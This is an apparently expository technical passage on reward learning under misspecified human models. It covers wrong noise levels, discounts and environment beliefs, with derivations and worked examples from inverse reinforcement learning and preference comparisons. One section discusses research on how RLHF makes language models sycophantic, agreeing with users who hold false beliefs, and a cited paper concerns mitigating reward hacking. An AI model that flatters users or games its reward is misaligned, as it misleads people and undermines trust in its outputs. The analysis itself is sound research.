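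In one example, an action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. Low values of $\theta$ favour actions near 0 and high values favour actions near 1. The learner sees a single action, $a = 1$, and infers that $\theta$ is about 1, but the true $\theta$ is about 0. When $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person choosing the action overvalues a tiny interval around $a = 1$, which makes actions there a billion times more probable than the learner's model predicts.

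The person is close to the model because the interval can be extremely narrow. If it is $10^{-15}$ wide, the person acts inside it less than once in a million choices. The observed action is "most likely" only in that the probability density peaks there. The theorem also starts with a fixed dataset and then constructs a person to fit it. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, and more data would usually expose it, since nearly all further actions would fall outside the interval. More data does not help with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which already assumes unlimited data.

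### When the reward error stays in proportion

The optimistic theorem bounds the average reward error by the model error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_H - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_g(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_f(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the inferred parameter vector, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\pi_g$ the person's real policy and $\pi_f$ the policy the model predicts for the true reward. The average on the right is over the states the person visits. The bound is linear in the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the errors in the predicted probabilities when those errors are small. Halving them therefore roughly halves the bound on the parameter error itself.

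The theorem requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the parameters. Write $\ell(u)$ for the log-probability of a given action in a given state when the parameters are $u$. The condition is that for some $c > 0$, and for every state, action and pair of parameter vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\ell(v) - \ell(u) \;\le\; \nabla \ell(u)\cdot(v-u) \;-\; \tfrac{c}{2}\,\|v-u\|^2.$$

The plot of an action's log-probability against a reward parameter must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Each action then has a single parameter value that makes it most likely, and its log-probability falls at least as fast as the parabola on either side of that value.

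With unlimited data, there is a short proof of the bound. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log \pi_f(a \mid s;\theta)$ over the person's actions. The learner picks the lowest point of $L$, and the curvature of $L$ is at least $c$, so

$$\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta_H-\theta^*\|^2 \le L(\theta^*) - L(\theta_H).$$

For any model, $L$ is at least the entropy of the person's real behaviour, and $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds that entropy by exactly the KL divergence. The right-hand side is therefore at most the KL divergence, which proves the theorem. Hong and colleagues give a longer proof that drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, which it need not be. The shorter proof avoids that step and also shows that only the learner's model needs the curvature, and only on average over the data.

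The condition can fail in very simple tasks. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person is in the centre of a 3×3 grid, and going up is the best action if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. As $\theta$ rises, the probability of going up falls and then rises again. Seeing the person go up therefore supports both low and high values of $\theta$, and a slight error in the model could change which one is inferred.

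The condition also fails whenever the parameters can change without changing behaviour. If the learner fits a separate reward to every transition, potential shaping is such a change, so $c$ is 0 and the bound puts no limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and note that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether to expect it in typical tasks.

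Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 show how both sides can be right. The squared distance between them is 0.000004, so a learner that confuses them easily satisfies Hong and colleagues' bound, although the STARC distance is 1. If the scale of the reward is known, the mistake reduces the return by at most 0.001, which hardly matters. If it isn't, and the person was careless about something important, the loss could be large.

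Hong and colleagues compare parameters because the reason to infer a reward, instead of copying the person's policy, is to use it in new environments, and some environments magnify any small disagreement between two rewards. They argue that nobody can bound the loss in performance without knowing the new environment. That is a good reason not to promise a bound on performance, but it doesn't make parameter distance a good substitute for one.

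### Ten people playing Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues also tested the optimistic theorem with people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer one number, the pad's horizontal position from 0 to 1, in three versions of the game that each put the pad in a different place.

Hong and colleagues pooled recordings of ten people playing with simplified controls, trained a policy to imitate them, and treated this policy as the true human. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the middle.

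The learner's model acted like the imitated human with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise like a near-optimal player. Raising $\alpha$ moved the model from the usual assumption of near-optimal play towards the truth, and both the KL divergence and the reward error fell. No small model error led to a very wrong reward. The pattern was the same when the learner kept the near-optimal model and the demonstrator moved gradually from near-optimal to human play. The reward error also grew no faster than in proportion to the model error when simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, had false beliefs about the physics or were still learning the game.

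This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The only unknown was a position, so the set of possible rewards didn't contain any reward together with its opposite, or anything like potential shaping. The human model also improved along a straight line that ended at the exact truth. Real improvements in modelling people are more likely to fix one bias and leave others, and the experiment doesn't show that each such fix makes the inferred reward better.

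### The same question for comparisons

Skalse and Abate's proof uses only the fact that policies change continuously with the reward. The preference probabilities in the logistic model also change continuously with the reward, so the theorem also applies to comparisons for any fixed list of pairs. If the two routes differ by 0.001 and $\beta = 10$, people prefer the better one 50.25% of the time. Someone who slightly prefers the more eventful clip, for reasons unrelated to the reward, could reverse the inferred order.

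Comparisons have no close counterpart to Hong and colleagues' misleading person. That construction relies on a sharp peak of probability within a tiny interval of actions, but a comparison has only two possible answers. If the model predicts a 73% preference for one answer, the prediction must be off by more than 23 percentage points for the other answer to be more likely, which is not a small error. This advantage comes from the small number of options, so demonstrations with only a few possible actions share it.

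If the reward is linear, a short derivation also gives an optimistic bound for comparisons. Suppose each segment has features, such as the number of steps on a rug, and its return is the sum of these features weighted by $w$. For pair $i$, let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two segments. Let $S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the logistic function, with $\beta$ absorbed into $w$. The model predicts a preference rate of $S(w^* \cdot x_i)$ for a person with true weights $w^*$. Suppose the real rate $p_i$ differs from this by at most $\delta$ on every pair.

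With many answers to each of $n$ pairs, logistic regression picks the weights $\hat w$ that minimise

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[p_i \log S(w\cdot x_i) + (1-p_i)\log\big(1-S(w\cdot x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The slope of this loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(S(w\cdot x_i) - p_i\big)\,x_i.$$

At $w^*$, each difference in brackets is at most $\delta$ in size, so the slope is at most $\delta X$, where $X$ is the average length of the $x_i$. At $\hat w$ the slope is zero. If the loss has curvature of at least $c$ in every direction between the two points, the slope must change by at least $c\,\|\hat w - w^*\|$ from one to the other. Therefore

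$$\|\hat w - w^*\| \le \frac{\delta X}{c}.$$

The parameter error is at most the largest error in preference probability multiplied by the typical size of the feature differences and divided by the curvature. This bound holds even if no reward explains the real rates $p_i$ exactly.

Comparisons have an advantage over Boltzmann demonstrations because the return of a clip is linear in $w$, so the loss has no separate minima like those in the 3×3 grid. In a demonstration, the value of an action is the return of the best plan that follows it, and a different reward can make a different plan best. This is why going up can be the best action for low and high values of $\theta$ but not in between. Comparisons lose this advantage if the reward is a neural network, because returns are then not linear in the parameters.

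The curvature itself can still vanish. It comes from the matrix

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S(w\cdot x_i)\big(1-S(w\cdot x_i)\big)\,x_i x_i^{\top},$$

which is zero in any direction that all the feature differences miss. If both clips in every pair spend the same time on the rug, the answers contain no information about how bad the rug is. Clips of equal length hide a constant reward per step in the same way. The experimenter can fix the rug problem by choosing different pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, similarly find that how well the comparisons connect the different options is one of two main factors in how much data a learner needs.

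The curvature also shrinks when answers are nearly certain, because $S(1-S)$ falls from 0.25 at a preference rate of 50% to about 0.01 at 99%. The table shows what the learner infers if the real preference rate is one percentage point lower than the model predicts for the true reward.

| Predicted preference rate | True gap in return, times $\beta$ | Inferred gap, times $\beta$ | Relative error |
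|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0 | 100% |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 5% |
| 82% | 1.52 | 1.45 | 4% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.75 | 7% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.89 | 15% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.50 | 35% |

An error in the other direction can be worse. If the model predicts 99% agreement and people in fact always agree, no finite reward gap fits their answers. When answers are split almost evenly, a small error in the preference rate causes the smallest absolute error in the gap, but the gap is so small that its sign could be wrong. The relative error in the gap is smallest when the preference rate is about 82%, so an experimenter worried about a wrong human model should prefer pairs on which people mostly, but not always, agree.

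### Preferences that no reward can explain

In the cases so far, the person's answers have been close to those the logistic model predicts for the true reward. Larger departures can reverse a conclusion. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies why language models trained on human comparisons tend to agree with users who are wrong. They use the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic comparison model with a separate score for each option.

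Suppose a user states a false belief and a language model has four possible responses. Responses $a$ and $b$ agree with the user, while $c$ and $d$ correct the mistake. The model produces $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and people compare pairs drawn with the same probabilities. The table gives the true preference rates and the rates implied by the best-fitting scores.

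| Pair | True preference for the first | Fitted preference for the first | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ over $d$ | 98% | 58% | 16% |
| $d$ over $c$ | 94% | 40% | 9% |
| $c$ over $b$ | 64% | 53% | 47% |
| $a$ over $b$ | 49% | 43% | 16% |
| $c$ over $a$ | 59% | 60% | 9% |
| $d$ over $a$ | 87% | 50% | 3% |

People prefer $b$ to $d$, $d$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Shapira and colleagues summarise the true preferences by the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, weighted by how often the language model produces each response. This average is +0.316, which favours agreement. If a set of scores could reproduce the preferences, this average would equal the average score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. But for the fitted scores, this difference is −0.066, which favours correction.

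The positive average comes entirely from the 98% preference for $b$ over $d$, which has log-odds of 3.9. In the other three pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, people favour the correction. The fit cannot place $b$ far above $d$ without also placing $c$ above $d$, but people prefer $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time. The result is a compromise, influenced most by the frequent comparison between $b$ and $c$.

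This example doesn't show that a small model error can reverse the sign, because the fitted rate for $d$ over $c$ is wrong by 55 percentage points. It is also debatable whether the fit got the sign wrong, since agreeing responses win only 48% of the mixed comparisons with the same weights. A plain count of wins therefore also slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound for small errors. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between $m$ and $1-m$, and the fitted probabilities are wrong by $e$ on average, then the fitted gap is at least the average log-odds minus $e/(m(1-m))$. The denominator shrinks as probabilities approach 0 or 1, just as the curvature does. In the example, $e$ is about 0.17 and $m$ is 0.02, so the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average log-odds exceed about 8.8.

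When no reward fits the preferences, the fitted reward depends on which pairs are compared and how often. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting finds the representable preferences closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If people compared all six pairs equally often, the same preferences would give a gap of about +0.30 instead of −0.066, and $d$ would rise from the lowest score to almost the highest. In a comparison study, the experimenter can check for this dependence by changing the mix of pairs and fitting again. This is harder with demonstrations, because the person's own behaviour determines which states supply the data.

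## A wrong noise level

Christiano and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for all their raters, and the usual training methods for language models still assume a single noise level for everybody. Researchers rarely have a good reason for the value they choose. With unlimited data, a wrong value matters little as long as the person's true $\beta$ is the same in every choice. It matters much more when the noise varies from choice to choice, and it then distorts the rewards inferred from demonstrations and from comparisons in different ways.

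### Why a constant error only rescales the reward

The standard models use $\beta$ and the reward only as a product. This is already clear from the formulas for Boltzmann demonstrations and logistic comparisons. For maximum causal entropy, multiplying the equation for the soft Q-value by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\beta R(s,a,s') + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

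Here too $\beta$ never appears without a reward or a Q-value attached, so $\beta R$ alone fixes the person's choices. If the true coefficient is $\beta^*$ and the learner assumes $\beta_H$, it infers

$$R_H = \frac{\beta^*}{\beta_H}\,R^*,$$

give or take potential shaping and redistribution.

In the three-state example, if the person has $\beta = 5$ and the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, the inferred rewards are five times too large. The routes then appear to be worth 4.5 and 4 instead of 0.9 and 0.8, but their ranking stays the same.

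Rescaling the rewards compensates for a wrong $\beta$ even when the person usually takes the worse route. If $s_1$ has a second exit, also worth 1, a maximum causal entropy person with $\beta = 5$ goes straight only 49% of the time, because the extra exit adds about 0.11 to the soft value of the detour. A learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ infers rewards half as large, and its higher $\beta$ also halves the bonus for the extra exit, so it fits the 49% exactly and still ranks the direct route first.

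Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong noise level is the only error we can make in either model and still be sure of inferring the right policy ordering. In their theorem for the Boltzmann model, the true $\beta$ can be any positive function of the person's whole reward function. People who want different things may therefore differ in how careful they are, but each person must have one $\beta$ for all their choices. The theorem for maximum causal entropy is the same, with the weight $\alpha = 1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$. In both cases the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is zero, however large the error in the parameter. The central lemma led to the same conclusion for comparisons of whole trajectories.

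Skalse and Abate also give a reason to expect this tolerance from other models. If a continuous model ignored the scale of the reward, we could shrink any reward towards zero without changing the predicted behaviour. By continuity, the model would then predict the same behaviour for every reward as for a reward of zero. The predictions of any continuous model that links behaviour to reward must therefore depend on the reward's scale, and that scale doesn't affect the policy ordering.

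### When the size of the reward matters

Rescaling the rewards is harmless only if nothing else enters the decision in fixed units. Suppose the person has $\beta = 5$, the learner assumes 10, and somebody later adds a toll of 0.07 to the direct route. The direct route is still better, at 0.83 against 0.8. But the learner inferred rewards of 0.45 for the direct route and 0.4 for the detour, so after the toll it values the direct route at 0.38 and takes the detour.

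Training for language models usually includes a toll of this kind. Developers maximise the learned reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the model they started with. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. If the starting model takes our two routes equally often and $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct reward gives a policy that goes straight 73% of the time, and the halved reward gives 62%. Assuming too low a $\beta$ inflates the reward and weakens the penalty, which leaves the policy freer to exploit any mistakes in the reward. Developers can offset a constant error by adjusting $\lambda$ until the results look right.

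They cannot do this if the noise differs between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) starts from a model in which each prompt has its own noise scale $q$, the inverse of $\beta$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward, assumes $q = 1$ for every prompt. The paper's formulas imply that DPO trains the language model as if the penalty on each prompt were $\lambda q$. The language model therefore changes least on the prompts where people's answers are noisiest, even if the difference in quality there is large.

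It is also possible to bound the loss from a wrong but constant $\beta$. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses which of several environments a person should demonstrate in next. It wants a reward that leads to good policies in all of them. The person follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the learner keeps the entropy bonus when it trains its own policy. If the learner assumes $\beta_H$ and the truth is $\beta^*$, the person's policy falls short of the best one by at most

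$$\Big(\frac{\beta^*}{\beta_H} - 1\Big)^2 \max_P \|\theta^*\|^2_{\mathcal{H}_P}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of true reward weights, and the last factor measures how sensitive the best policy in environment $P$ is to the scale of those weights. Up to constant factors, the learner's total loss is this shortfall plus an estimation error. The estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds of demonstrations, but more demonstrations do not reduce the shortfall.

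In the three-state example with $\beta_H = 10$, the loss is about 0.0007 if $\beta^*$ is 7.5 and 0.0028 if it is 5. Doubling the mismatch therefore roughly quadruples the loss, consistent with the square law. This loss includes the entropy bonus, however. A learner that dropped the bonus and took the best route would go straight in both cases and have zero loss.

The bound also holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the rescaled weights stay within the learner's limit, and the rescaled reward is very close to the true one. Villin and colleagues use $\beta_H = 20$, trajectories of 100 steps and features of length at most 1 in their experiments. With these values, if the part of the reward that demonstrations can reveal has length 1, the closeness condition allows $\beta_H$ to be wrong by only about five parts in a million. These constants are worst-case, and the square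 law may hold well beyond them, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a $\beta$ that is wrong by a factor of two.

### Small datasets

A wrong $\beta$ can also change which route the learner ranks higher when it has a prior belief about the reward and little data. Suppose its prior for the direct route's advantage is a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, which favors the detour. It then sees 20 choices, 15 of them for the direct route.

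If the learner assumes $\beta = 10$, the most probable advantage is now about +0.07. If it assumes $\beta = 1$, the most probable advantage is about −0.05, because it treats the person as careless and gives each choice little weight. With 200 choices in the same proportions, the learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ also infers a positive advantage, 0.27. Too high a $\beta$ gives each choice too much weight, so a few slips can override a sensible prior. With only two routes, the arithmetic is the same for demonstrations and comparisons.

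Even a learner with the right $\beta$ gets less information from noisier people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that if people judge a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving their $\beta$ lowers this to 75%. In a small simulated gridworld, its proposed method tolerated a cut in $\beta$ of about a tenth but did worse when $\beta$ was halved. This test made the answers themselves noisier, so it does not isolate the effect of assuming the wrong $\beta$. Other experiments vary that assumption directly.

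### Demonstrations when the noise varies

People are more careful in some situations than in others. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann learner still recovers the right optimal policies if, in every state, the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. Under that condition, the noise can vary between states in any way.

To see why, consider what the learner does with the action frequencies $\pi(a \mid s)$. It infers Q-values that satisfy

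$$\beta_H\, Q_H(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ does not depend on the action. The most frequent action in each state therefore gets the highest Q-value. Some reward always has these numbers as its optimal Q-values, namely $Q_H(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\max_{a'} Q_H(s',a')]$, so the most frequent actions are the optimal ones under the inferred reward. The converse follows too: if some other action is more frequent than the best one, the learner will think that action is better.

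The theorem guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, but it may still rank other policies wrongly. Suppose $s_1$ has one exit worth 1 and another worth 0.2, and a third route from $s_0$ is worth 0.5. The person has $\beta = 10$ at $s_0$ but only 1 at $s_1$, so they take the better exit 69% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ everywhere infers that the exits differ by 0.08 instead of 0.8. It still takes the direct route and ranks the two exits correctly, but it values the detour through the worse exit at 0.74 instead of 0.16. If the direct route and the better exit both closed, it would choose this detour over the third route.

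The guarantee also depends on the learner using the Boltzmann formula. If both exits are again worth 1 and the direct route's value drops to 0.78, the detour is better, and a Boltzmann person with $\beta = 10$ takes it 55% of the time. A maximum causal entropy learner with the same $\beta$ attributes part of the detour's appeal to having a choice of exits, so it infers a value of about 0.74 for the detour and wrongly ranks the direct route higher. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of which errors leave this learner's optimal policies intact.

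Carelessness might also vary within a plan. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a model in which people choose a whole path after multiplying the reward in each state by that state's own $\beta$. With our discount, a person with $\beta = 10$ at $s_0$ and 20 at $s_1$ would compare 9 for the direct route with 16 for the detour, and would nearly always choose the detour, although it is worse. The best action is no longer the most frequent, so the theorem does not apply. Lerner points out that we cannot tell from one person's data whether they care little about a state's reward or are merely careless there. The paper is preliminary and has almost no experimental results, but this point follows from the algebra alone.

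### Comparisons when the noise varies

With comparisons, noise that varies between pairs can reverse the inferred order of two options, even if people usually choose the better one in every pair they see. For example, suppose people compare clip A with clip B and clip C with clip B, but C is harder to judge. The learner assumes $\beta = 1$.

| Pair | True gap in return | True $\beta$ | Preference for the first | Inferred gap |
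|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| C over B | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 |
| A over C | −1 | not asked | not asked | 0.6 |

The learner infers that A is better than C by 0.6, but C is actually better than A by 1. More answers about the same two pairs would only make the learner more confident in this error.

In a demonstration, the human chooses among all the actions available in a state at once, under the same noise, so the learner can see directly which action is most frequent. Here the learner never sees a choice between A and C. It compares them through B by adding and subtracting gaps, which is valid only if both gaps are in the same units.

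Asking people to compare A with C directly would help, because a majority would prefer C whatever the noise on this pair. That majority would also be a sign that the learner's model is wrong, since the model fitted to the first two pairs predicts that only 35% of people prefer C.

However, the new answers don't always correct the fitted reward. No reward matches all three preference rates, so the fit is a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues showed that each pair counts in proportion to how often people compare it. If $\beta$ is 1 for the new pair, 73% of people prefer C to A, and the fit puts C ahead once people compare A with C about 0.29 times as often as each of the other two pairs. If $\beta$ is 0.2, only 55% prefer C. The fit then still puts A slightly ahead when people compare all three pairs equally often, and C overtakes A only once they compare A with C about 1.33 times as often as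 each of the other pairs.

Taking the majority answer for each pair would avoid the problem, but it requires asking about every pair that matters. A hundred clips form 4,950 pairs, while 99 comparisons are enough to link them in a chain.

Random assignment helps if the noise comes from the raters and not from the clips. Suppose half the raters have $\beta = 2$ and half have 0.2, and each pair goes to a random rater. Raters then prefer the better clip 72% of the time when the true reward gap is 1, and 79% of the time when it is 2. The learner underestimates large gaps relative to small ones, but the preference rate still rises with the true gap. If people also compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the clips by their total wins, which is the correct order. The reversal occurs only if the noise depends on the clips, or if careless raters see a different selection of clips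 from careful ones.

Language-model data partly avoid the reversal, because people normally compare two responses to the same prompt. If the noise depends only on the prompt, as in Khorasani and colleagues' model, it acts like noise that depends only on the state in a demonstration. The inferred rewards keep the order of the responses to each prompt, but the gaps between rewards can't be compared across prompts. A reward model that shares its parameters across prompts can still carry errors from one prompt to another.

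### Estimating the noise

The learner could correct a wrong noise level by estimating $\beta$ separately for each rater or question. This requires more information than the preference rate for a single pair, since a 60% preference may mean a small reward gap or a large gap with a lot of noise.

One way to estimate how noisy raters are relative to each other is to compare their answers on the same pair. Suppose one rater compares A with B and prefers A 73% of the time, while another compares C with B. If the second rater also compares A with B and prefers A only 55% of the time, the log-odds for that pair are 1 for the first rater and 0.2 for the second. The second rater is therefore five times as noisy, and correcting for this raises C's lead over B from 0.4 to the true value of 2. This only works if the dataset records who gave each answer and the learner uses that record. *PEBS* (2026)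 points out that the standard method pools all the answers and ignores who gave them. *PEBS* instead estimates a separate calibration for each rater, and pulls these estimates toward each other so that raters with few ratings do not get extreme values.

Other recent work lets the noise vary by annotator, context or response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, describes a separate $\beta$ for each annotator as a common approach, and cites newer models in which $\beta$ depends on the context or the annotator's characteristics. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and a spread around it.

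The overlap argument assumes that the raters want the same thing. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, a 50% split looks like pure noise. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives groups of raters with different values their own rewards and noise levels. The original ambiguity then returns within each group, because halving both a group's rewards and its noise scale leaves its answers unchanged.

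For demonstrations, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) estimates a $\beta$ and a bias in the reward for each demonstrator, together with the reward they all share, so more precise demonstrators count for more. Beliaev and Pedarsani warn that pooling everyone yields an averaged policy, which performs badly if many demonstrators are poor. This is a problem for a system that imitates the average. But by Skalse and Abate's theorem, a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data will still find the optimal policy if the demonstrators differ only in noise and each takes the best action most often, because the pooled group then does too. Biases are more serious. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that several shared rewards can fit the data equally well, since a bias common to all the demonstrators cannot be distinguished from part of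 the reward.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer one response. Khorasani and colleagues convert these reports into margins, which are fixed amounts by which the better response's reward should exceed the other's. They compute the model's score for a pair by subtracting the margin from the reward gap and dividing by the prompt's noise scale $q$. They prove that known margins can determine $q$ only if the margins are not additive. Suppose the margin is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. These margins are additive because they equal the differences between three numbers, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so a change in the rewards can compensate for any change in $q$. If the margin for A over C is 3, no such numbers exist. Adding the model's scores for the first two pairs and subtracting its score for the third then cancels the unknown rewards and leaves $1/q$.

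Most prompts in their data have only one pair, which can never meet this condition. They therefore train a small network to predict $q$ from features of the prompt. They restrict $q$ to values between 0.5 and 2, so it can differ at most fourfold between prompts, less than the fivefold difference in the A, B and C example. They don't claim that the result is the true noise level. Their best method beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts, as judged by a reward model. But that method also used the margins and corrected for response length, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the noise estimate.

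The time people take to answer is a signal that is easier to collect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap $r$, with random jitter. The person answers when the evidence reaches a threshold $a$ on either side. The choices then follow the logistic model with $\beta = 2a$, and the average time is $a \tanh(ar)/r$. A hasty person has a low threshold, so they answer quickly and noisily.

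In the example, the thresholds are 0.5 for A against B and 0.1 for C against B, so people answer the second question about 23 times as fast. The speed suggests haste, since a near-tie at the same threshold would take longer. But a learner that uses response times while assuming a single threshold mistakes the hasty answers for very strong preferences, whereas choices alone made them look like weak ones. Dividing the average choice (counting +1 for one option and −1 for the other) by the average time gives $r/a$, so if the learner takes $a$ to be 1, it infers gaps of 2 and 20.

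The log-odds of the choices give $2ar$. Multiplying them by $r/a$ cancels the threshold and leaves $2r^2$, which recovers the true gaps of 1 and 2 as long as the jitter is equally strong for everyone and the recorded times exclude time spent reading the question. Sawarni and colleagues treat the threshold as known in their main analysis, but show that the learner can still recover the reward up to scale if the threshold is unknown but constant.

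## A wrong discount or wrong beliefs about the environment

A constant error in the noise level only rescales the reward. A wrong discount is more harmful, because it changes how the learner trades early rewards against late ones. Wrong beliefs about the environment change how the learner trades one possible outcome of an action against another. Both errors are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how fast people discount vary widely, and that it is often hard to infer someone's discount from their behaviour.

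In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that, given a wrong discount or wrong beliefs about the environment, the standard models of demonstrations cannot guarantee even the right optimal policies. Their 2024 work on sensitivity shows that, in the worst case, even a nearly right discount does not lead to similar policies, contrary to what they had presumed. If the learner assumes any discount other than the person's, however close, it cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. A learner with no data could guarantee a distance of 0.5. This theorem applies to every model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including the optimality, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. It holds in every environment where at least one choice affects what happens next.

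### How a wrong discount reverses the order

In the three-state example, the person discounts at 0.8 and values the direct route at 0.9 and the detour at 0.8. Suppose the learner knows $\beta$ but assumes a discount of 0.95. Let $x$ be the reward it infers for leaving $s_1$, and fix the direct route at 0.9. To match the person's choices, the detour must be worth 0.8 at the learner's discount, so the step into $s_1$ has to earn $0.8 - 0.95x$. Every value of $x$ fits the data equally well. At the person's own discount, however, the detour is then worth

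$$0.8 - 0.95x + 0.8x = 0.8 - 0.15x,$$

which is more than 0.9 if $x$ is below about −0.67. With $x = -2$, for example, the step into $s_1$ earns 2.7 and the detour is worth 1.1. Policies in this example differ only in how often they take each route, so the inferred reward ranks all of them backwards and its STARC distance from the true reward is 1.

The rewards that fit differ from one another by potential shaping at 0.95. The shaping adds $0.95\,\Phi(s_1)$ to the step into $s_1$ and subtracts $\Phi(s_1)$ from the step out. At a discount of 0.95 the two changes cancel, but at 0.8 they leave $0.15\,\Phi(s_1)$, which outweighs everything else if the potential is large enough. If the learner assumed 0.81, the remainder would be only $0.01\,\Phi(s_1)$, and $x$ would have to be below −10 to reverse the order. Reversing the order takes larger rewards when the error in the discount is smaller, but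 the theorem doesn't limit their size.

Whether a better learner could avoid the problem depends on which discount we should use to judge the result. If the person's impatience is part of what they want, the right discount is 0.8. The data then contain enough information, and the learner's only mistake is choosing a bad reward from those that fit the data. It could instead choose $x = 0$, which puts all the reward at the moment of choice and makes the detour worth 0.8 at every discount.

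The same trick works for any Boltzmann person, by a short derivation that is not in Skalse and Abate's papers. Let the learner always choose

$$R_H(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta_H}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

Under this reward, the best action in every state earns zero, so every state has an optimal value of zero, and the discount and the transition function drop out of the learner's equations. Up to scale, this reward is the person's optimal advantage, which is a shaped version of the true reward. It therefore orders policies correctly at the person's discount, provided the person is right about the environment. But it only records which choices the person favoured in this environment. If somebody built a new road to $s_1$, the reward would assign zero to leaving $s_1$, although that step is worth 1.

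If the impatience is a lapse and we want the system to plan at 0.95, no rule for choosing among rewards can help, because the data can't distinguish between rewards that favour different routes at 0.95. For example, a person might get a reward of 0.8 for entering $s_1$, −1 for leaving it and 0 for the direct route. At a discount of 0.8, both routes are worth zero, so the person takes each half the time. Someone with the opposite rewards behaves the same way. At 0.95, the detour is worth −0.15 to the first person and 0.15 to the second. The STARC distance between their rewards is 1, so no learner can guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward, even if it correctly models both people as discounting at 0.8.

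This ambiguity also arises for people who are not indifferent. In their longer 2024 treatment, Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behaviour the model can produce, some of the rewards that explain it are arbitrarily close to opposite at any other discount.

### How wrong beliefs about the environment do the same

Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for the transition function. If the learner's transition function differs from the one the person acts on, even for a single action in a single state, the learner again cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. Here the cause is that redistributing reward over successor states is harmless only under the right transition probabilities.

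Their example is a square grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, a person who steers right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. On a dry floor, the person moves exactly as they steer. The following two rewards have the properties that Skalse and Abate describe.

| Movement | Reward $R_1$ | Reward $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
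| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

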